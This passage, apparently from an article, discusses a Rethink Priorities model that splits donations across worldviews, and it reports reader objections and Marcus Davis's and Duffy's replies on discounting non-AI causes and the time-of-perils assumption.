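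The distant future doesn't dominate the overall allocation because the model doesn't simply add up these scores. Five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined weight of 30%, exclude everything more than a century away. At launch, about 46% of donations went to animal welfare.

One reader doubted that so much should go to animals when AI might soon make today's charities irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already cuts the value of all work outside AI safety by 40% for this reason. He based the 40% on his own judgement and informal conversations with several people, some of them at AI laboratories. He said that raising the cut to 90% would send little more money to AI, because under many of the worldviews, work with a small chance of success isn't worth funding even when the alternatives are less valuable. The larger cut would also apply to work on pandemics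 and nuclear war, so total funding for catastrophic risks would fall.

Another reader worried that the researchers' backgrounds in animal welfare and catastrophic risk might have influenced the many subjective choices. Davis answered that all organisations in this field have biases, which is why Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions, and asked critics to say which inputs they thought were wrong.

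Duffy named one such input, the assumption that humanity is living through a time of perils, which largely underlies the model's estimates for catastrophic risk funds. Duffy said that a future version could include other paths for the risk and reduce the weight of each later year as Bernard proposed. Either change could lower the value of AI safety work for the worldviews that count the distant future, but would not affect the five that ignore everything beyond a century.
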